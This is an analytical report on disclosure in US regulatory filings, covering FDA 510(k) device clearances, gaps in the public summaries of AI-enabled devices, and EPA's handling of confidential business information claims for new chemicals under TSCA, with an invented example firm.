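*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examined 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) process and subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. FDA uses Class I for defects with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The study identified predecessors for 127 of the devices, and 56 of these (44.1%) had relied on a predecessor with a Class I recall of its own, which FDA's rules allow.

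Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predecessors for a total of 265 later devices. Devices that relied on a recalled predecessor were 6.4 times as likely to face a Class I recall themselves as matched devices that did not (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40). This doesn't show that the newer devices inherited their predecessors' defects, because some kinds of device may be harder to make safely. Finding out would require comparing the designs and test results.

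A companion paper in the same issue of *JAMA*, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), covered far more devices. An algorithm extracted the names of predecessors from public documents on 35,176 devices that FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. FDA recalled 4,007 of them (11.4%), including the less serious Class II recalls. Only 0.8% of the devices cited three or more predecessors that were under recall at the time, but their chance of recall was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of devices whose predecessors had no current recalls. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 15.8 points.

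Chains can also show how far a type of device has drifted from its origins, since small differences between successive devices can add up to a large difference between the first and the newest. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* applied this idea to a surgical robot. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predecessors of meshes that FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015, and concluded that regulators should abandon a system based on equivalence claims with no clinical data and little other testing. That is a strong recommendation to base on public records, although names and dates are enough to show an outsider that a chain is long.

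The public chain of predecessor devices can have gaps, because a firm that files a statement instead of a summary does not have to publish the name of its device's predecessor. A researcher may have to write to the firm for it.

### Judging a single clearance

A reader needs test results to judge whether FDA was right to clear a device, and summaries often contain very few. In the best-known study of the problem, Diana Zuckerman and colleagues at the National Center for Health Research, a Washington think tank, looked for public scientific evidence that devices were safe and effective or substantially equivalent to their predecessors. They examined 50 implants that FDA cleared between 2008 and 2012, including hip, heart, spinal and dental implants, and 1,105 predecessors of those implants. They found such evidence for 8 of the 50 new implants (16%) and 31 of the 1,105 older ones (3%), according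 to the American College of Cardiology's *New Investigations Target FDA Approval and Safety of Implanted Medical Devices* (2014).

The figure for older devices may be low partly because FDA did not require summaries before April 1991 and its online collection covers devices cleared after March 1996. The figure for new implants is harder to dismiss. The National Center for Health Research's *Lack of Public Scientific Evidence on the Safety and Effectiveness* reports that the public record held no evidence of how a new implant differed from its predecessor, even where the predecessor had been permanently recalled over deaths or serious injuries.

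HealthDay (2014) reported that the makers of the other 42 implants had given FDA no scientific evidence, but that cannot be established from the public record. FDA disputed the findings, replying that public information is generally limited because of what the law requires manufacturers to provide. The think tank allowed for two explanations. Either the firms had no solid data, which would mean that FDA was clearing implants on weak evidence, or they had data and left them out of their summaries, which would be a failure to publish.

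Audits of devices that use artificial intelligence have run into the same difficulty. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the public summaries of 691 such devices that reached the market between 1995 and July 2023. Nearly 97% of the devices came through 510(k) notices, and most were for radiology.

| Information | Share of the 691 summaries without it |
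|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity (the share of true cases the device detects) | 76.0% |
| Number of test sites | 81.6% |
| Demographic characteristics of the people tested | 95.5% |

Some of these gaps may exist because the measure doesn't apply. A program that sharpens scans does not diagnose anything, so it may have no sensitivity to report. But a reader who doesn't know how many people were in a test cannot tell whether a good result was luck. Where summaries did give a sample size, it ranged from 5 people to 374,160. Only six devices had data from a randomised trial, and three reported outcomes for patients.

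Reporting has improved in some areas but not in others. Lin and colleagues found that devices from 2021 onwards were more likely than earlier ones to come with an assessment of demographic bias (19.3% against 2.5%), but less likely to come with safety assessment results (13.4% against 36.8%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024. Fewer than one in five of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people a device correctly identifies as healthy), and 15.5% included race or ethnicity.

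Researchers can fill some of the gaps from other public sources. A 2026 study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, combined FDA's database with a radiology catalogue, a clinical trial registry and a database of medical papers. This method can find a trial that a summary left out, but not one that a firm ran without registering or publishing it. More than three devices could therefore have been tested on patient outcomes.

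### The manufacturers' case for withholding data

Device makers have an unusually strong reason to worry about who reads their filings. A firm can base its own notice on a competitor's device, and the competitor's file shows which tests FDA accepted and how the competitor answered FDA's questions. Thompson describes 510(k) notices as immensely popular with requesters because they reveal so much about a competitor and about the regulatory path for one's own product. Full disclosure would let latecomers benefit from testing that the first firm paid for.

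The general worry that disclosure discourages research applies most strongly to clinical studies. FDA does not need clinical data for most 510(k) devices, and Rosecrans and Norden put the share of notices that include such data at 10% or more. A firm that ran a study when its rivals had not would therefore have more information to reveal to them.

These arguments work well for test protocols, engineering drawings and raw data. They are weaker for basic results, which are unlikely to be trade secrets after the airbag ruling, though they can still qualify as confidential commercial information. A sensitivity figure helps a doctor decide whether to trust a device but does little to help a rival build one. Much of what the audits found missing is basic information of this kind, such as the number and ages of the people tested. The summary rule already requires some of it when a firm relies on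 clinical tests.

Some firms evidently tolerate disclosure. Lin and colleagues found test or validation data online for 28.4% of the AI devices in their sample that FDA cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with 1.6% of those cleared earlier.

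## Chemical notices, where secrecy is claimed item by item

Under EPA's regulations, everything in a premanufacture notice goes into a public file except the items that the firm claims as confidential, and the firm must make each claim when it files the notice. Merging firms, by contrast, don't have to make a claim, because their entire notice is kept confidential automatically.

Section 14 of TSCA, which Congress rewrote in the 2016 Lautenberg amendments, governs these claims. Firms must now justify most claims when they make them, EPA must review some within 90 days, and many expire after ten years. EPA (2023) put the detailed procedure into part 703 of its regulations.

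### Making a claim

The firm files online. According to EPA's *Making CBI Claims in TSCA Submissions*, most forms have a checkbox beside each field that may hold confidential information, and the firm ticks the box to claim the contents as confidential. If it doesn't, EPA may publish them without further warning. A firm that doesn't claim the chemical's identity as confidential in the premanufacture notice cannot do so once production starts.

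An official of the firm must then certify that:

- the firm has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential;
- no other federal law requires its disclosure;
- the firm has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position;
- the firm has a reasonable basis to believe that nobody could readily discover the information through reverse engineering.

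Knowingly making a false statement in a secrecy claim is a crime. The statement about harm resembles part of the test that the Supreme Court removed from Exemption 4 in Argus Leader. EPA approves a claim only if it meets both the harm requirement and Exemption 4, so a chemical maker has to show more than the grocers did in that case.

A firm substantiates each claim by answering a set of questions. It must explain what harm disclosure would cause, why the harm would be substantial, and why it is probable "rather than just possible". It must describe its precautions to keep the information secret and say whether the information already appears in a patent, a safety data sheet, an advertisement or any other public document. It must also report earlier rulings on the information by an agency or court, and state whether less than ten years of protection would be enough.

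When a firm has to justify keeping a chemical's identity secret, EPA also asks whether the chemical leaves the factory, whether a competitor could identify it by analysing the product, and whether its name would reveal how the firm makes it. Unless the chemical is already publicly known to be on the American market, an official of the firm must certify that they searched the internet for it and found no reference to it.

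EPA's *Frequent Questions about TSCA CBI* says a firm must do more than assert that it would lose a competitive advantage, although it may reuse one answer for several related claims. The firm may also claim its answers as confidential without justifying that additional claim. An outsider may therefore be unable to see either the information or the firm's reasons for withholding it.

EPA estimated that the 2023 rule would add 2,945 hours of work in its first year across about 1,100 affected firms, or less than three hours each on average. The 2016 statute had already imposed the duty to justify claims, so this estimate leaves out much of the work the whole system requires.

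If the firm claims the chemical's identity as confidential, it must supply a generic name for use in public documents. The generic name must describe the molecule's structure as specifically as practicable, so a brand name does not qualify. In most cases the firm may hide only one structural element, and it must explain why if it wants to hide more. Some commenters urged EPA to check every generic name. EPA replied that this would be impractical, particularly where firms do not have to supply the reasons needed for a proper check. EPA can still tell a firm to provide a better name.

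The firm must also provide a public copy. EPA's software can produce this from the form, using the ticked boxes. For attachments, such as test reports, the firm makes the public copy itself, removing only the passages it has claimed as confidential. EPA may reject a copy that is blank or much shorter than the original.

If any of these pieces is missing, EPA tells the firm that its claim is deficient, holds the filing for up to 10 business days, and pauses the review period for the chemical. The pause keeps a firm from using up the waiting period by filing an incomplete claim. The review resumes once the firm fixes the problem or the 10 days run out. EPA may deny a claim that the firm has not corrected.

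Some commenters wanted EPA to reject deficient filings outright, or to immediately publish any information with a deficient confidentiality claim. EPA expected that approach to provoke long lawsuits and thought a short pause would get information to the public sooner.

### The seven exemptions

For seven kinds of information, section 14 excuses the firm from giving reasons and EPA from routinely reviewing the claim. The list below paraphrases EPA's *What to Include in CBI Substantiations*:

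1. specific information about the processes used to make or process a chemical, mixture or article;
2. marketing and sales information;
3. information that identifies a supplier or customer;
4. the full composition of a mixture, with the percentage of each ingredient;
5. specific information about the use or function of a chemical or mixture in a process, mixture or article;
6. the specific volumes that a firm produces or imports;
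7. the specific identity of a chemical before anyone first offers it for sale, if the firm claimed it as confidential in its advance notice.

The firm still has to claim these items and sign the certification, but it can skip the questions. It cannot claim secrecy for certain information, such as a general description of its process or of the chemical's uses, or general information on production volumes in aggregated form.

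The seventh exemption matters most for an advance notice. Because the firm files before production begins, the exemption covers almost every new chemical at first. Outside scientists would also like to know the chemical's identity more than anything else in the notice. With its exact structure, a toxicologist can search for published studies of it and compare it with closely related chemicals that have already caused problems.

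There is still a reasonable case for the exemption. Rivals cannot analyse a product that nobody sells, so a chemical's name may be worth more to them before the launch than after it. According to EPA, production usually begins months after the notice, sometimes years, and in some cases it never begins. A firm that had to predict the competitive harm from disclosure that early would often be guessing.

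### What the D.C. Circuit decided in 2024

Before the 2023 rule, firms that had claimed a chemical's identity as confidential had to justify the claim and submit it for EPA review once the chemical was on sale. The new rule dropped this requirement. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the exemption ends when sales begin.

In December 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument. Edwards read the statute's phrase about the time before the first offer for sale as describing which claims are exempt, not how long they stay exempt. Congress also listed the events that require or allow EPA to reopen a claim, and a product launch is not one of them.

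So an identity claim in a premanufacture notice can remain unexamined long after the chemical reaches the market. But EPA must review the claim if someone requests the information under FOIA, if EPA has reason to believe the claim is invalid, or if EPA finds in a formal risk evaluation that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. None of the seven exemptions applies in such a review, so a single FOIA request can force a firm to justify claims it originally made by ticking a box, though the requester has to know about the notice and be willing to wait.

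The ruling also has less practical effect than it seems to, because the firm must make a separate confidentiality claim when production begins and it files a notice of commencement. To have the chemical's identity listed on the confidential part of the national inventory, the firm must give full reasons this time, and EPA must review the claim within 90 days. If EPA denies the claim, the name can go on the public part. EPA does not then reopen the premanufacture notice, but both filings have the same case number, so a reader could probably match the name to the old redacted file.

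Two industry associations separately challenged the rule and won. Their case concerned accession numbers, the random six-digit codes under which confidential chemicals appear on the public part of the inventory. A company that buys such a chemical may know only its number and generic name, and EPA lets it use those in required reports. But the 2023 rule also required the buyer to claim and justify secrecy for an identity it did not know. If the buyer did not, EPA could treat the secret as abandoned and publish the name, even though the manufacturer had protected it properly.

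The court struck down this requirement. A firm that reports a number has not revealed the molecule, and it can hardly certify that a substance it cannot name would be difficult to reverse engineer. The judges also noted that a buyer might want its supplier's secret to become public. EPA had acknowledged the problem but wanted to address it in later rules, and the court did not allow the delay.

EDF also objected that under the rule EPA "may" publish unclaimed information, whereas older rules required immediate disclosure. The court again sided with EPA. TSCA forbids the agency to disclose properly claimed information, but requires it to publish only certain categories of the rest. EPA had explained that it would release unclaimed information on request, but wanted discretion over the timing where there was little demand. The default of openness therefore works partly like FOIA, because someone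 may have to request the information before EPA releases it.

### An invented notice

Suppose an invented firm, Larkfield Additives, wants to make dodecyl 4-chlorobenzoate for gearbox oil. The molecule has a chlorinated ring at one end and a tail of twelve carbon atoms at the other. Larkfield considers the tail's length its discovery, so it proposes the generic name "alkyl 4-chlorobenzoate", which discloses everything except that length.

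| Item | What Larkfield tells EPA | Does Larkfield claim it? | What the public copy contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Larkfield Additives | No | Larkfield Additives |
| Identity | Dodecyl 4-chlorobenzoate | Yes, without reasons, as nobody sells it yet | Alkyl 4-chlorobenzoate |
| Use | Reduces wear in wind turbine gearboxes | Yes, without reasons | Lubricant additive |
| Process | Catalyst, temperatures and order of steps | Yes, without reasons | A general description |
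| Production | 40,000 kg in the first year | Yes, without reasons | A blank, or at most a broad range |
| Customer | The name of a turbine maker | Yes, without reasons | A blank |
| Releases to water | 200 kg a year from one plant | Yes, with reasons | A blank |
| Worker exposure | 12 people, up to eight hours a day | No | 12 people, up to eight hours a day |
| Fish toxicity test | The full report | Only the chemical's identity | The results, without the exact name |

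Larkfield has to give reasons only for hiding its releases to water. It argues that a rival who understood the process could use the release figure to work out the plant's total output. This argument is specific enough for EPA to test by asking how precise the calculation would be. Larkfield's other secrecy claims may be just as good, but nobody has asked it to defend them.

A reader of the public copy still learns that Larkfield plans to make a chlorinated compound for lubricants, that twelve people will work with it, and that one test measured its toxicity to fish. A chemist could look up related compounds, but tail length affects how readily such a compound dissolves in water and builds up in fat, so related compounds with short and long tails might point to different conclusions.

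The reader also cannot judge the danger to a river near the plant. The danger depends on how toxic the chemical is and how much of it reaches the water, and both the production volume and the release figure are missing. EPA's reviewers have these numbers. If they conclude that the river is safe, an outsider can check whether Larkfield tested the chemical on fish but cannot redo the calculation.

### How the clocks line up

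Different deadlines apply to the chemical and to the confidentiality claims.

| Step | When the clock starts | Length |
|---|---|---|
| EPA reviews the chemical | When the firm files its notice | 90 days, not counting pauses |
| The firm corrects a deficient claim | When EPA tells the firm about the problem | Up to 10 business days |
| EPA reviews a claim, if it is one that EPA must review | When EPA accepts the filing | 90 days |
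| The firm gets warning before disclosure | The business day after EPA gives notice that it has denied the claim | 30 days |

Suppose EPA reviews Larkfield's chemical and its secrecy claim for water releases at the same time, and takes the full 90 days for each. On day 90 it allows manufacture and rejects the claim. Larkfield then gets 30 days' warning, during which it can sue to keep the release figure secret, so EPA cannot disclose it until about day 120. By then the plant may have been running for a month. Outsiders might see from the figure that EPA had underestimated the danger, but it would be too late to influence the decision.

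EPA would have to reject the claim by about day 60 for the figure to become public by day 90. Even then, nobody outside the agency would have time to analyse the figure and comment. A lawsuit could delay disclosure much further.

The example also depends on EPA reviewing the claim. EPA generally reviews claims for information other than a chemical's identity in only one of every four filings, and it would not routinely review the identity claim in Larkfield's notice.

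The public may not learn of a notice until its review period has ended. EPA's *Certain New Chemicals Receipt and Status Information for November 2025 December 2025* (2026), published on June 5, 2026, announces the filings EPA received from November to January and asks for comments. The standard review period is 90 days, so it had ended by May 1 for every premanufacture notice received in those months, unless EPA had paused or extended the review. Some of the files may have been available earlier, but anyone who relied on this announcement would have missed the standard review period.

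EPA has a faster procedure for emergencies. It must disclose even information properly claimed as confidential if that is necessary to protect health or the environment against an unreasonable risk. The firm normally gets 15 business days' warning, or none if the harm is imminent and substantial. The procedure helps when EPA has recognised a danger, but is much less useful to an outsider who suspects that EPA has missed one.

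### The ten-year limit

Most claims lapse after ten years unless the firm asks for an extension of up to ten more. For an item such as a release figure, the ten years run from the date of filing. For a chemical's identity, they run from the first approved claim that any firm made after the 2016 amendments. A company that filed in 2024 may therefore have needed an extension in 2026 because another company had claimed the same identity in 2016.

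The first claims reached the limit on June 22, 2026. In January, EPA explained the procedure in a Federal Register notice, *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026). The agency must warn firms at least 60 days before a claim expires, directly or through a public list. A firm that wants more time must request an extension and give reasons at least 30 days before the expiry date.

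EPA was still building the online tool for these requests at that point. In its January press release, EPA (2026) promised not to release anything until companies had been able to apply. The law firm Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that officials said they were "scrambling" to prepare the system, and it puts the number of affected filings at several thousand by the end of 2027. Companies worried about keeping track of old claims after staff had left, and some wanted to renew them by chemical rather than by filing.

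The tool was ready by April 24, when EPA (2026) announced the first list of claims, those due to expire by the end of July. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that advises chemical companies, called the timely release promising. The announcement came 59 days before the earliest expiry date, one day short of the required notice, though EPA may have contacted the affected firms sooner. The list gave case numbers, dates and types of filing but no company names (Beveridge & Diamond, *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*), so firms had to compare it with their own records. By the end of May, EPA had also posted lists of companies.

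EPA must review every extension request, not just a sample, according to its *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), the slides for a May webinar. But for most information other than a chemical's identity, a firm can certify that its original reasons are still true instead of writing a new explanation of why a rival would still want ten-year-old information.

A firm that misses the deadline loses its protection without further notice, but if EPA is late with a warning or a decision, the information stays secret until the agency acts. This is fair to firms, which should not lose a secret through the regulator's mistake, but a staff shortage at EPA therefore leads to more secrecy.

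Just before the first claims expired, EPA had still not published expiry dates for every confidential chemical, according to its *CBI Claim Expiration*, updated on May 29. The agency was also still working to remove from its lists filings that were not due to expire, and it warned that it might already be too late to extend some filings on the June and July list.

EPA may leave information unpublished even after a confidentiality claim expires. TSCA requires the agency to disclose chemical identities that no valid claim protects, but lets it choose whether to publish most other information. A reader who wants a release figure whose claim has expired may still need to request it.

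The ten-year limit also does not apply to the seven exempt kinds of information, so firms never have to renew the claims that EPA does not routinely check at the start. If EPA had upheld all of Larkfield's claims, the claim for the water-release figure would expire after ten years unless Larkfield renewed it. The production volume, the customer's name and the process details would stay secret until Larkfield withdrew its claims or EPA learned that they did not qualify.

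## Checking claims and finding the excessive ones

Someone has to check a confidentiality claim for EPA to learn that it does not qualify, and hardly anyone did during TSCA's first forty years. Companies had little reason to limit their claims, and many claimed confidentiality for information that did not meet the legal test, a practice known as overclaiming.

Firms can overclaim in good faith. A manager who is unsure whether a rival could use a figure will usually claim it, because the firm can drop the claim later but cannot take back a disclosure. Excess claims burden the regulator, which has to guard whatever firms mark as secret. In 2010 EPA kept paper copies of this material in a secure centre and opened them only to staff with special training and clearance, so even colleagues in other EPA offices had trouble seeing them.

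### Why a weak claim pays

Suppose Larkfield Additives, the invented firm with the gearbox chemical, wants to hide its plant's address. It sees a 5% chance that a rival would use the address to take $10,000 of business, so disclosure has an expected cost of $500. TSCA requires harm to be probable, so the claim would fail any review.

Larkfield may still gain by making the claim. Its expected gain is $500 times the chance that EPA does not review the claim, minus the cost of making it and any expected penalty. The figures below are invented, but $200 is a plausible cost for written reasons. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request* priced the first-year work under its new claims rule at about $92 an hour, so $200 covers a little over two hours.

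| Arrangement | Expected value of secrecy | Cost of claiming | Expected penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick a box; EPA reviews 1 claim in 100 | $495 | $10 | $0 | $485 |
| Tick a box; EPA reviews 1 in 4 | $375 | $10 | $0 | $365 |
| Give written reasons; EPA reviews 1 in 4 | $375 | $200 | $0 | $175 |
| The same, with a $1,000 penalty for a rejected claim | $375 | $200 | $250 | −$75 |

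Reviewing one claim in four instead of one in a hundred reduces Larkfield's gain by only a quarter, because without a penalty, a rejected claim leaves the firm roughly where it would be if it hadn't made one. To deter Larkfield, the penalty would have to exceed $29,500 if EPA reviewed one claim in a hundred, or $700 if it reviewed one in four and required firms to give reasons. Reviewing every claim would also deter Larkfield, as long as EPA did it promptly, because the address stays secret until the claim is reviewed.

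For a sound claim, the chance of losing the $10,000 might be 60%, so secrecy would be worth $6,000. Even if EPA wrongly rejected one such claim in ten, the $1,000 penalty would cost the firm only $25 on average. A penalty can therefore discourage weak claims without much effect on strong ones, provided EPA usually judges them correctly.

### The record before 2016

Under the old system, a firm's position was close to the first row of the table. EPA officials estimated that about 95% of premanufacture notices contained some information that the firm claimed as confidential, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, mostly concerning health and safety studies of chemicals already in use, so a claim in a notice for a new chemical was even less likely to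 be challenged.

Five years later, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Needs a Coordinated Plan to Oversee Its Toxic Substances Control Act* (2010) gave a slightly lower estimate of up to 90% of premanufacture notices. EPA had been receiving about 1,500 of these notices a year. The report found that EPA did not systematically verify claims and deferred to the firms. Some of the supposedly secret information was available in the manufacturers' own advertising or other EPA databases.

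The 90% and 95% figures count any notice with at least one claim, and most firms that invent a chemical probably have something worth hiding, so the figures do not measure overclaiming. The few claims that EPA did examine are better evidence. GAO reported that firms withdrew nearly all the claims EPA challenged. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010), by a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, describes similar results from a pilot programme that EPA began in 1990. It summarises a study that EPA commissioned from Hampshire Research Associates in 1992. EPA challenged every claim in a batch of health and safety filings, and in each case the firm withdrew or narrowed the claim.

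One of those firms had reported a possible danger from a chemical while hiding both its own name and the chemical's. When asked why, the firm said the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to do more research before causing public concern. The Hampshire study concluded that firms were apparently using confidentiality claims "to avoid embarrassment or adverse public reaction".

EPA chose these claims partly because they looked doubtful, so the near-total withdrawal rate cannot be applied to ordinary claims. Some firms may also have given up a valid claim because defending it cost more than the secret was worth. But the claims EPA did not choose very likely included some invalid ones too.

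Challenging a claim took far more work than making one. EPA staff had to ask the firm for its reasons, assess them, ask for consent to release the information, and, if it refused, persuade EPA's lawyers to deny the claim. The firm then had 30 days to go to court. An employee who wrongly released confidential information could face criminal charges, but a firm that made an invalid claim faced no penalty, according to Denison.

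In a review of old inventory filings, EPA found that it had withheld health and safety data on 530 chemicals even though their makers had not requested secrecy. In 2010 it also began reviewing more than 16,000 confidential chemical identities, according to EPA's *TSCA Confidential Business Information*. The inventory still had roughly 18,000 confidential entries in 2019, which suggests that the review had not shortened the list much, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same chemicals.

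### How EPA reviews claims now

Before the 2016 amendments, EPA challenged confidentiality claims only occasionally. It must now review every claim that a chemical's identity is confidential once the chemical is on sale, and a representative sample of at least 25% of other non-exempt claims. Both kinds of review have a 90-day limit.

EPA samples every fourth submission that contains non-exempt confidentiality claims. It leaves out filings with only exempt claims. Larkfield's original notice would be eligible only because it claimed its water releases as confidential, and it would have a one-in-four chance of selection.

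Reviewers first check the paperwork, such as the certification, the written reasons, the public copy and the generic name. If those are in order, they consider whether the reasons support the claim and look at earlier rulings and other relevant material. They judge each claim in the context of its own filing. For example, EPA might let a company keep its name confidential in a report on a chemical that is not yet on sale, but not in a report on a chemical it is widely known to make. When EPA denies a claim, even in part, it must explain why in writing, and the company can appeal to a federal district court.

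Reviewing every fourth filing is a good way to measure overclaiming, because the sample includes ordinary claims and its denial rate should be close to the rate for the whole pool. A reviewer who looks only at suspicious filings will catch more bad claims per hour but learn little about the rest. EPA's published totals combine the sample with the identity reviews, so readers can't calculate the sample's denial rate from them.

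### What the approval and denial figures show

EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* covers cases received from June 2016 to April 1, 2025. EPA had made 10,693 final determinations, approving all the claims under review in 6,483 cases, denying all of them in 3,042, and splitting its decision in 1,168. The first figures EPA published, which National Law Review reprinted, looked much better for the firms. The table also includes EPA's June 2020 and October 2024 editions.

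| Cases received by | Determinations | Approved | Denied | Split | Cases in which the firm withdrew all its claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 572 | 523 (91.4%) | 15 (2.6%) | 34 (5.9%) | 415 |
| June 2020 | 1,581 | 882 (55.8%) | 602 (38.1%) | 97 (6.1%) | 430 |
| October 2024 | 10,229 | 6,333 (61.9%) | 2,846 (27.8%) | 1,050 (10.3%) | 570 |
| April 2025 | 10,693 | 6,483 (60.6%) | 3,042 (28.4%) | 1,168 (10.9%) | 573 |

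Firms could still appeal 10 of the 15 denials in the first row. In 2021 EPA began counting a filing about several chemicals as several cases, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

The approval rate fell from 91% to 61%, but firms did not necessarily start making worse claims. EPA may have begun to issue denials in cases where firms would earlier have withdrawn. The last column shows that firms had withdrawn all their claims in 415 cases by June 2019, and EPA leaves those cases out of its determinations. If withdrawals count as unsuccessful, along with denials and split decisions, the failure rate was 47% in the first table and 42% in the latest. EPA does not say why firms withdrew, though, and some may have ticked a box by mistake.

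Most of the change happened within a few months. A December 2019 release listed 667 determinations, of which 609 were full approvals. By June 2020 EPA had made 914 more determinations, and only 273 of those (30%) were full approvals. A shift that abrupt seems more likely to reflect a batch of similar filings or a change in EPA's practice than a change in how thousands of firms behave. Recent decisions have also been less favourable to firms than decisions overall. Subtracting the October 2024 figures from the April 2025 ones leaves 464 determinations (150 approvals, 196 denials and 118 split decisions), although corrections to older cases could account for part of the difference.

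Chemical companies can point out that EPA upheld every claim under review in 61% of the cases it decided, and at least some claims in 72%. Industry representatives told GAO in 2005 that firms make their claims in good faith, and that information may later stop being sensitive. If a firm's secret has appeared in a patent since it filed, EPA would deny the claim even though the firm did nothing wrong when it filed.

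A denial rate also counts paperwork errors, such as a forgotten certification, the same as bad-faith claims, such as an attempt to hide an embarrassing test. An approval does not prove that a claim was valid, because reviewers make mistakes and mostly see the firm's side. And the rate leaves out the seven exempt kinds of information, which make up most of what Larkfield hid.

EPA publishes a spreadsheet of individual determinations that should help identify excessive claims. It lists each case's filing type, so readers can separate new chemical notices from other filings. It also shows whether the decision concerned the chemical's identity or other information, and summarises EPA's reason. The reasons are less useful, at least in the first release. Denison (2020), in *EPA still has a very long way to go on transparency*, found that 608 of the 609 full approvals had the same one-sentence explanation,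 that the filing met the legal requirements and the firm's reasons were adequate. The denials also used a standard sentence, stating that EPA had found one or more of the claimed items in a public source. This suggests overclaiming rather than a missing form, but it doesn't identify the item or show whether the firm should have known it was public.

Denison also compared some approvals with the public files. EPA had approved every claim in one notice whose eight-page safety data sheet appeared in the public copy as a single blank page. Denison's employer was in a long dispute with EPA over these rules and had reason to look for bad examples, but anyone can check this one in the public file.

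### Old inventory claims in the totals

The totals also include claims to keep old entries on the chemical inventory secret. These claims are weak evidence of how firms behave when they notify EPA of a new product. The 2016 amendments required firms to request and justify continued secrecy for chemicals still in use. In May 2020 EPA listed 2,812 chemicals that it expected to lose their confidential status, according to *CBI Information for the 2020 Chemical Data Reporting Submission Period*.

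In 2021, EPA identified 390 chemicals listed as confidential whose names firms had already reported openly in routine production reports (National Law Review, 2021). EPA announced in *Now Available* (2021) that it would move 377 of them to the public part of the TSCA inventory. It moved another 579 identities in August 2023 and 1,109 in May 2024, according to its *Updates to Confidential Status of Chemicals on the TSCA Inventory*. Only some of these moves followed a review of a firm's reasons for confidentiality. In other cases, the claim had lapsed or another filing had already revealed the name.

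EPA (2025) extended the deadline for reviewing the inventory claims by another year, to February 2026, two years after the date Congress originally set.

EPA had roughly 7,400 unfinished cases, according to its April 2025 page. The page appears to show 17,364, but the categories would then add up to almost 10,000 more cases than the stated total of 25,027. The October 2024 edition has a footnote marked "1" in the same place, so the real figure is almost certainly 7,364. That leaves the categories 156 cases short of the total, too small a gap to change the rough figure. In the six months between the two editions, about 1,900 new cases arrived and EPA closed about 1,400. The agency attributed much of an earlier rise to the production reports that chemical makers file every few years, so new chemical notices may be only a small part of the unfinished cases.

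### The missing question about reverse engineering

A reviewer depends heavily on the questions on the form. *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (D.C. Cir. 2019) was about questions that EPA had removed from its form for inventory claims.

TSCA requires a firm to substantiate its confidentiality claim as well as sign a statement about reverse engineering. EPA's draft rule had more than twenty questions, including several about reverse engineering. The final rule, issued in 2017, kept the statement but dropped every question that would have tested it. EPA said it wanted to get the answers more succinctly.

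Judge Millett, writing for the court, was not persuaded: "succinctness means no unnecessary words; it does not mean no words at all." EPA's lawyer had agreed that a chemical identity does not qualify for protection if others can readily work it out. If a rival can identify the molecule in a laboratory, keeping its name secret mainly withholds it from people without laboratories.

The court also rejected EPA's argument that the environmental group had no right to sue because nobody could show that one more question would change any particular decision. EPA gathers the evidence for its decisions through these questions, and the group did not have to prove that a better form would have produced a different result.

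The court found the omission arbitrary and told EPA to address it, but left the rule in force in the meantime. The group lost its other four arguments, including one that only the company that first claimed a chemical's identity as confidential, or its successor, should be able to maintain the claim. The court held that any manufacturer or processor of the chemical may do so, which makes it easier to keep old identities secret.

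Environmental Defense Fund's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Public’s Right to Know about Chemicals in Use* (2019) predicted that EPA would allow fewer confidentiality claims after the ruling. Denials rose sharply within about a year, but the published totals do not show whether the ruling caused the increase. Denison found no mention of reverse engineering in the first set of determinations, which EPA released eight months after the court's decision. EPA's current rules include questions about reverse engineering.

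### Ways to discourage weak claims

Asking firms to justify confidentiality claims when they make them is the remedy with the longest record. EPA required this for new chemicals until 1982. According to Denison's summary of the Hampshire study, about 70% of notices claimed the chemical's identity as confidential between 1979 and 1982, and 92% did by 1990. Dropping the requirement probably contributed to the increase, but firms were also learning over those years that EPA rarely objected.

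The study also looked at the Toxics Release Inventory, a separate programme under which factories report their releases of listed chemicals. In 1988 firms made only 23 trade secret claims in more than 70,000 forms. The programme required firms to give reasons at the start, with certification by a senior official. It also punished false claims, limited what firms could claim, and published each form with the withheld items marked. These five rules applied together, so the contrast with TSCA doesn't show which of them mattered. Firms also have less to hide about a chemical already in use than about one they haven't launched.

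Requiring written reasons has some effect even if nobody reads them, because someone at the firm has to think of a plausible harm. The effect weakens once the firm has a standard paragraph to paste into each filing. Audits can catch a paragraph that sounds plausible but is untrue. Some checks take so little work that regulators can run them on every filing, such as searching a firm's other reports for the information it now wants to hide. That kind of comparison exposed the 390 chemicals in 2021.

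Expiry dates make the firm do the work of deciding whether an old secret is still worth defending. In 2005 industry representatives told GAO that they did not object in principle to renewing claims if the deadline came at least five years after filing. TSCA's ten-year claims began to expire only in June 2026, so it is too early to know how many firms will let them lapse. Mondaq's *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims* advises companies to review their old reasons and update them where appropriate, rather than just reuse them. Expiry does nothing about an invalid claim during its first ten years, which may be most of a product's commercial life.

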